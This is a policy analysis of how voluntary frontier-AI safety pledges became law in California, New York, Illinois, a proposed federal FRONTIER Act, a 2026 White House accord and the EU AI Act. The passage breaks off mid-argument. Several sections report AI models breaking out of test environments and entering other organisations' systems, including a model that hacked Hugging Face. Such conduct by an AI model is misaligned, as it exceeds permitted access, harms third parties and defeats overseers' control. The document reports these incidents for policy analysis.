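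Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who passed them in 2026. The amended act uses SB 53's definitions and thresholds, so its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed the audits, after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

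The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI now lists the act among the laws it has supported, but in July 2025 the AI Safety Index marked down OpenAI and other companies for lobbying against state bills.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois included in its law the audits that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent, which cites NBC News. Technology lobbyists opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them, and OpenAI says it supported the bill.

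The Illinois act closely follows California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

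The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and with its own framework. If Northlake promised and completed one week of testing, it would pass, even if every expert thought it needed two months. The law still improves on the voluntary system. For example, nobody outside Inflection could check its account of how it protected its weights, but an auditor under a law like this one could.

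Illinois is less specific about who the auditors should be. It has no system for licensing and supervising them like the one in a recent federal proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Auditors' qualifications and independence matter because a company that hires its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

### California's rules for auditors

California took up that problem two months later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither bill restored the audits the state had removed from SB 53.

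California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. The Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 813* describes them as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such assessments, sponsored the bill. A January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the work to an existing agency instead. It is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, so no company has to hire one of these organisations.

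AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, regulates people who carry out audits that state law requires. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may perform these audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected them to create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

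Together the two laws prepare for compulsory audits of safety frameworks but don't introduce them. This order makes some sense, because when the Assembly committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, it delayed them until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. A register by 2029 would fit that timetable if legislators ever restored the requirement.

OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that it had not previously endorsed some of that year's California bills but had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement may well be sincere and could help similar bills elsewhere, but it came too late to help these two pass the legislature.

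### From pledge to clause

The table compares the main promises to governments with the three laws that cover frontier developers.

| | Voluntary pledge | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Seoul: publish a safety framework with thresholds | Publish one, follow it and justify changes | Similar duty | Similar duty, with audits |
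| Test results | White House: publish safety test results for significant new models | Publish summaries by the day of release | Similar duty | Similar duty |
| Incident reports | White House: share information about risks with companies and governments | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | None | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel inside large companies | No comparable protection | Similar to California |
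| Audits | Seoul: explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors | None | Every year from 2028 |

The first two rows show the pledges' influence most clearly, and the people behind SB 53 acknowledged it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI used almost the same words. Anthropic wrote in its letter to the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" it and many other companies already followed.

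SB 53 also matches the substance of the White House pledge on details such as the security of model weights, though its wording is new. The pledge covered unreleased weights and threats from insiders, and SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

Companies' published frameworks and reports also helped legislators write the law. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that SB 53 would require companies to report on their tests but not their thresholds. To show why thresholds mattered, it quoted documents in which Google and OpenAI had disclosed how close their models were to dangerous levels. One was the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which Google had published late. The committee then added thresholds to the bill.

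Other clauses, such as whistleblower protection, had no counterpart in the pledges made to the White House or in Seoul. Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers because an employee who reports a company for ignoring its own safety policy may not be reporting anything illegal, and so may have no protection. SB 53 addresses this by making it illegal for a company to ignore its framework, and by protecting staff who report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law.

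The most demanding promise, the pause commitment made in Seoul, is missing from the table. SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, came closest to making it compulsory. SB 53 requires a company to consider its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, but leaves the decision to the company. California therefore wrote into law the promises that companies were mostly keeping, while the pause commitment, which they had the strongest commercial reasons to break, remained voluntary.

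### Do official texts cite the evaluations?

The findings in SB 53 are close to the evaluators' conclusions. The legislature wrote that major developers have voluntarily established safety frameworks as good practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting must be mandatory and standardised.

That criticism was a late addition. The July draft recorded only that companies had already committed to safety protocols and to releasing the results of risk assessments. The finding gives no source, so it is unclear whether the second edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, also published in July, changed legislators' minds. The timing fits, but legislators could have noticed the problem without the index, since the Assembly committee had already observed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth".

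Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the only index that appears in either the committee's September analysis or the Senate's. In a letter that the Senate analysis reproduces, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that some of the required contents of a safety protocol mirrored parts of that index, and that the governor's expert report cited it prominently. Neither analysis mentions the AI Safety Index, the Seoul Tracker or SaferAI's ratings.

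This is the best documentary evidence that an evaluation shaped a clause, but the claim comes from supporters of the bill, who wanted to show that it rested on respected research and didn't say which elements they meant. They were also describing a draft that the legislature later shortened. The index contributed its list of questions, and nobody cited the companies' scores as a reason to pass the law.

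The legislative and legal analyses quote Governor Newsom's veto message and signing statement, but the quoted passages don't mention any evaluation of companies' promises. The veto message calls for rules based on evidence, and the signing statement presents SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

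The scorecards may have influenced the New York and Illinois laws, but this isn't established. Both laws share a template with California's SB 53, so anything that shaped SB 53 reached them indirectly. The audits in the Illinois law match what evaluators had been asking for. The Brennan Center and SaferAI had both concluded that outsiders couldn't verify companies' claims without audits. But California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had included audits in 2024, before either organisation published its assessment.

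### The same people on both sides

The personal connections are much easier to document. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of the California report, helped create the transparency index and co-wrote the study that scored companies on their White House pledges. Two of his colleagues on the index, Percy Liang and Alexander Wan, also worked on the report. Its recommendation for more transparency drew on their years of experience measuring how little companies disclosed.

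This doesn't mean the White House study itself influenced the law. The report came out in June 2025, two months before the study. Bommasani may have known some of the study's results by then, but nothing in the legislative analyses suggests that legislators did.

Encode is the most direct connection between the AI Safety Index and the state laws. It sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, is a reviewer for the index. But this is weak evidence that the index's grades influenced the laws, because Encode was already sponsoring SB 1047 months before the first index appeared.

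The Midas Project, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute registered their support for SB 53, as did dozens of others, but this doesn't show that they changed the bill's text.

### Where companies had more influence

On some points, legislators preferred industry's advice to that of the experts Newsom had appointed. Bommasani and colleagues warned against using company size to decide which developers a law covers, since small developers can build influential and risky models. The Assembly committee still added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure it took from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

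The report also argued that transparency is not sufficient without independent evaluation. The committee agreed in July 2025, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but the audits were gone by September. The committee attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns, so the opponents' influence is at least as well documented as any influence the evaluators had.

The leading companies haven't always pushed for less regulation. OpenAI now promotes what it calls reverse federalism, in which states copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. But in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) also warned states against "policy creep" and against taking on technical reviews that federal experts could do better. A shared template makes compliance easier for companies but could discourage states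 from trying stricter rules, such as Illinois's on audits.

In August 2026, after the hack involving Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed expanding SB 53. One proposal would require a company to promptly notify any organisation whose security its models had breached during development or testing. Fortune (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the expanded requirements could push more costs onto smaller developers. If the new rules applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold, they would add little cost for start-ups, but larger rivals that had spent less than OpenAI on monitoring might have to spend more.

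## How far has Washington moved from promises to law?

Congress hasn't passed a law that requires AI companies to test frontier models or follow their own safety frameworks. The Trump administration has relied on new promises, most recently in September 2026, when six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. The most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the state laws and let the government halt work on a dangerous model. But President Trump opposes federal legislation, and the bill appears to have made no progress since July.

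### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden's October 2023 executive order built on the companies' voluntary pledges by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

For the rest of that year, Republican leaders put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into replacing Biden's order. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the legal research institute LawAI, Bullock (2026) writes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". In December Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework in an order he signed. His administration published an outline for legislation in March 2026, according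 to the consulting firm EY.

The mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an earlier version had allowed 90 days, and the White House had cancelled plans to sign it in May over fears that the order would slow American companies down. The final order explicitly doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, which is unsurprising because participation is voluntary.

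Ten days later, in a step very close to licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to another powerful model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock accepts that the decision may have been justified, but he objects that officials seemed caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The government can therefore restrict a model even without an AI law, but companies and the public can't predict when it will do so or on what grounds.

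### Two drafts of a federal law

On 4 June, two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. Its rules for frontier developers borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and added compulsory outside audits, as Illinois was about to do. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Overriding state law with federal law is known as preemption.

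Several other members of Congress from both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act).

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
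|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers audit large developers twice a year | Annual compliance audits for large developers, plus licensed verifiers for very large ones |
| Power to halt a model | None listed by DLA Piper or Bullock | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal law | No provision |
| State laws it would block | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
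| Duration | Three years for the main duties and for preemption | No expiry date |

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, the California Democrat Scott Peters, crediting the improvements to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". The changes fit that account at least in part. Bullock had asked in particular for narrower preemption, a clear way to enforce the auditors' findings, and protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law. The July bill meets most of the first request and some of the second. It drops whistleblower protection altogether, although Obernolte also sponsors a separate House bill that would provide it.

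### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in California. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For very large developers, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up, a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

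Duties accumulate from one tier to the next, according to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report with each new model, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk, and reports serious incidents to the government within 72 hours.
- **Large developers** also publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. They hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with it.
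- **Very large developers** also hire a verifier, licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

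Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. In California a company can satisfy the law with a very thin document. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms". The FRONTIER Act would let the government reject a framework like that.

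The verifiers are the other big addition. Suppose Northlake, the fictional company with the biology test, is a very large developer that has promised to attack its filters for only one week before release. As in Illinois, a compliance auditor would pass Northlake if it completed the week. But the verifier would have to say whether one week was enough, and would report to the government and Northlake at the same time, at least every six months. Northlake would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. Northlake would have to publish the report, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

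The bill gives verifiers some reason not to be lenient with clients they want to keep. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had warned the company and been ignored. But the bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

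The standard the verifiers would apply is a more serious weakness. They would accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test is sensible in principle, but SaferAI's study of frameworks found that companies were worst at this kind of analysis, probably because the methods don't exist yet. A company could also defend a very dangerous model by predicting that it would cure cancer.

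Northlake also might not have to follow the verifier's advice. The bill penalises a company that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or misleads the government about its response, but doesn't expressly require the company to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but in discussing the June draft, Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague language. Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained that no law or proposal required a company's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and the FRONTIER Act would at least require someone to say whether they were.

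### Fines and emergency orders

The ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation, the same as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. Northlake, in the earlier example, gained far more than that, $2 billion a year, by rushing its release. The US attorney general could also seek a court order to make a company comply, and that threat may matter more than the fines. State attorneys general could sue too if they had signed up to receive the companies' reports.

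The emergency powers are much stronger. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its release, its development or the company's own internal use of it. The process would work like this:

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a verifier.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. In a sufficiently urgent case, the order can come first.
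3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but only with a new finding each time that the danger is still imminent.

A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before then, courts could hear only constitutional objections. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, so Northlake would lose money by continuing. Anyone who wilfully ignored an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

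This comes closer than any state law to making the Seoul pause commitment compulsory. Unlike under that commitment, though, the government would decide when to stop, and it could do so only when disaster was near. A company that had merely let its safeguards fall behind its models might never be ordered to stop. Much would also depend on the Secretary. Before the bill was introduced, Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, then Secretary, had generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

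The emergency section would also bar any other official, including the president, from using another route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 episode, at least in the form it took in June.

### Should a federal law replace the states' laws?

Child safety advocates and most people in AI safety opposed the June draft, mainly because of preemption. Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good, but still called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He argues for a federal law because AI could become a serious national security problem within ten years, perhaps within two. In his view, only the federal government has the resources and legal authority to deal with that, and it can't build up the expertise in a few months, so it should start now even if its first rules are imperfect.

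He adds that federal agencies are better at writing detailed regulations. Under the Illinois law, companies pay their own auditors, and he expects the auditors to compete by being the least demanding. A federal agency could license them and set minimum standards. He doesn't think Illinois has the capacity to run such a system for companies based in other states.

Bullock objected to how much state law the June draft would have overridden in exchange. Courts tend to look at what a state law does rather than what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft could have blocked a law about the use of chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock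 thought it would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly several states' laws on chatbots and children. He worried even more about laws that states hadn't written yet. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so blocking state laws might leave the country with a 2026 framework when models are much more dangerous.

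The companies and the bill's sponsors, by contrast, favor a single federal standard. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". OpenAI's blueprint, published the same week, proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then overriding the state versions. One standard would spare companies from meeting different deadlines and filing several versions of the same report. The saving is probably modest for companies this size, particularly since California, New York and Illinois already share a template.

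A single standard could also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal agency would test models before release but couldn't block them. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, would let the government block a release.

Bullock had said it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents to replace only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that, preempting state rules in those three areas but leaving states free to protect children, enforce consumer and privacy laws, and apply general laws to AI companies. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas.

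But a few problems remain. The preemption is permanent, whereas the June draft would have forced Congress to reconsider after three years. It also seems to take effect at once, while large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's plan. The bill also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that federal law doesn't already impose, parts of SB 53 might remain in force. The sponsors presumably don't intend this, since they say they want a uniform national standard.

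The public would also lose some protection. SB 53 bars large companies from making misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The federal bill penalises false statements only in particular documents, such as the reports that accompany new models and the reports a very large developer sends the government after a verifier's assessment. Some companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would no longer need a framework, because they spend less than $1 billion on AI over three years. The exchange still looks worthwhile overall, since no state has anything like the verifiers or the emergency orders. It would be much easier to defend if the preemption had an expiry date and did not begin until the federal duties did.

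Congress would have to act to turn these promises into federal law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made obsolete the recommendations of an earlier House AI task force, which Obernolte had co-chaired.

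### The Hugging Face hack and the Joint Commitment

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was probably referring to this incident when she said that a leading system had reached "systems it was never supposed to touch". She argued that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

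Other AI companies had this problem too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta disclosed an incident. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack. Duball recounts that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. If that is right, OpenAI's problem was mainly that nobody had the power to make it act on the warnings it received.

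The incidents and the calls to slow down that followed led to a meeting at the White House on 29 September. Trump and six company leaders signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the first White House commitments in 2023, did not sign this one.

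Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four points at length. Each company promised to:

1. set up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
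3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The second and fourth points address what reportedly went wrong at OpenAI, because executives in a hurry would find it harder to ignore a team that has real authority and reports to the board.

The document carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. The text does leave room for a law: "over time, it may make sense to codify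 these steps".

Critics focused on the lack of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a still harsher verdict in its headline, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Londono of the Cato Institute was more favourable and saw the document as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

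Even some of the signatories presented it as unfinished. Zuckerberg said the idea was "that this is a start". Amodei said the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Huang was more optimistic and saw no conflict between innovation and safety.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2026

The two White House documents have surprisingly little in common.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
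|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders before release | Continuous monitoring during training and deployment |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings to set standards and good practice |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Not in the four points |
| Outsiders who find flaws | Reward them | Not in the four points |
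| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or similar tools | Not in the four points |
| Public reports | One for every significant new model | Not in the four points |
| Benefits and harms to society | Research on harms, and AI for problems such as cancer | Not in the four points |
| Internal checks on the controls | None | A dedicated team |
| Independent audit | None | Yes |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
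| Penalty | None | None |

The 2026 text is better on how a company governs itself, the area where SaferAI had found the most room for improvement. It also covers the training stage, while the 2023 text dealt mainly with release. That is an improvement because several of the recent incidents happened during tests, before the public could use the models.

But the public learns less, because the auditors report to the company's board and none of the four points requires anyone to publish their findings. Wang and colleagues could at least score the 2023 commitments from what companies had published. Under the Joint Commitment, a company's public record might look the same whether it kept every promise or broke most of them.

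Some of the promises also overlap with duties the companies already have or will soon have. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that internal controls and outside audits appear in state or federal proposals. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. The accord could bring those audits forward by a year or more, but without the state's power to fine a company that skips them.

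### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House published a timetable that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

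None of those dates has arrived, so it's too early to say whether the companies are keeping this promise. The timetable makes part of it easy to check, as the Seoul deadline did. Outsiders will see whether each company has announced a roadmap, and they can ask who its auditor is. They won't necessarily learn what the auditor found, or when the audit will end, because there is no deadline for finishing it. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor then did little work.

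The auditors also need a standard to measure against. They will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but for now each company decides what its controls are meant to do. The January deadline is for companies' internal standards, so a company with low standards could get a clean audit.

The standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July might solve that problem, but there is no sign yet that it exists. The accord's promise of regular meetings on standards could be a step towards it. Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he didn't give them any power to set rules or punish anyone.

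Common standards would stop a company from quietly weakening its own, but the members of a standards body could still agree on weak ones, especially if nobody outside the industry had a vote. A federal regulator supervises the stockbrokers' body that Hassabis took as his model. An AI standards body could get similar supervision if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the bill would require large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices and would give the Under Secretary the power to set the minimum.

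## How have Europe and Britain handled the same question?

The European Union has binding safety rules for the most powerful models, and a regulator that can fine companies or take their models off the market. It hasn't fined an AI developer under these rules yet, and its first major case may depend on whether the rules cover what happens during a company's own tests. Britain has no such rules or regulator, although it hosted the first global summit on AI safety and helped secure the Seoul commitments.

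### A binding law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must document its models, but the safety duties cover only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has this risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from hackers and report serious incidents.

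The EU's AI Act covers all this in a few lines, and a separate Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must find another way. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest defence against a fine, which is more than companies risked by ignoring their White House pledges.

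The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and asks a company to:

- write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance, and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- assess each model for at least four dangers, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, help with hacking, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, and look for others;
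- go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable;
- protect the model's weights, including from insiders;
- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified;
- give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or slightly later in some cases;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

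The third of these is close to the Seoul pause commitment and has the same weakness, because the company decides which risks are acceptable. Under the Code, the fictional Northlake could still promise only one week of attacks on its filters, but it would have to justify that limit to the AI Office, which can investigate if the justification is poor.

### Who signed, and who objected

About two dozen companies signed the whole Code in summer 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't on the first list of signatories.

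Mistral's signature is surprising, since it never published the framework it promised in Seoul and later came last in the AI Safety Index. It has now again promised a framework for any model above the threshold, this time to a European regulator.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His complaint about uncertainty had some basis, because the Code often requires "appropriate" measures without defining them. But not signing doesn't remove the uncertainty, since Meta still has to obey the Act, with even less guidance on how to do so. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Shortly before the Code appeared, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years because the rules were unclear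 and overlapped.

### What civil society won and lost in the drafting

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code over about ten months and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the experts, while civil society had far fewer chances to speak.

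The biggest dispute was about discrimination and other threats to people's rights. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Digital rights groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final text requires companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but it doesn't put discrimination back on the compulsory list.

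Groups that wanted outside testing and whistleblower protection got more of what they asked for. The Code makes outside evaluation the normal practice, and signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the AI Office. But the public gets much less information than the regulator, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Evaluators like SaferAI may therefore have little more to read than before, even if the AI Office receives hundreds of pages.

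Companies don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model either. The office may first see the model report on release day, which leaves it no time to object beforehand.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission could do little to enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving false information in reply to a formal request.

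If Northlake had annual sales of $50 billion, its maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is far more than any American state could impose, but less than the $2 billion a year Northlake gained by rushing. The power to withdraw a model is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI, whose model hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, whose models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its legal power lets the AI Office insist on better answers, which the Brennan Center could not do when it received a poor one about the elections accord.

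Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, but she didn't name them. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin writes that the Commission's security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

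Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could begin that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". So the Commission had not formally accused either company of breaking the law.

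### Does the law cover a company's own tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Without it, a university or start-up might have to comply with the whole Act just to try out an idea. Some lawyers argue that the exemption also protects OpenAI and Anthropic, because both incidents happened during tests.

The Commission could make at least three replies. One is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to attack anyone.

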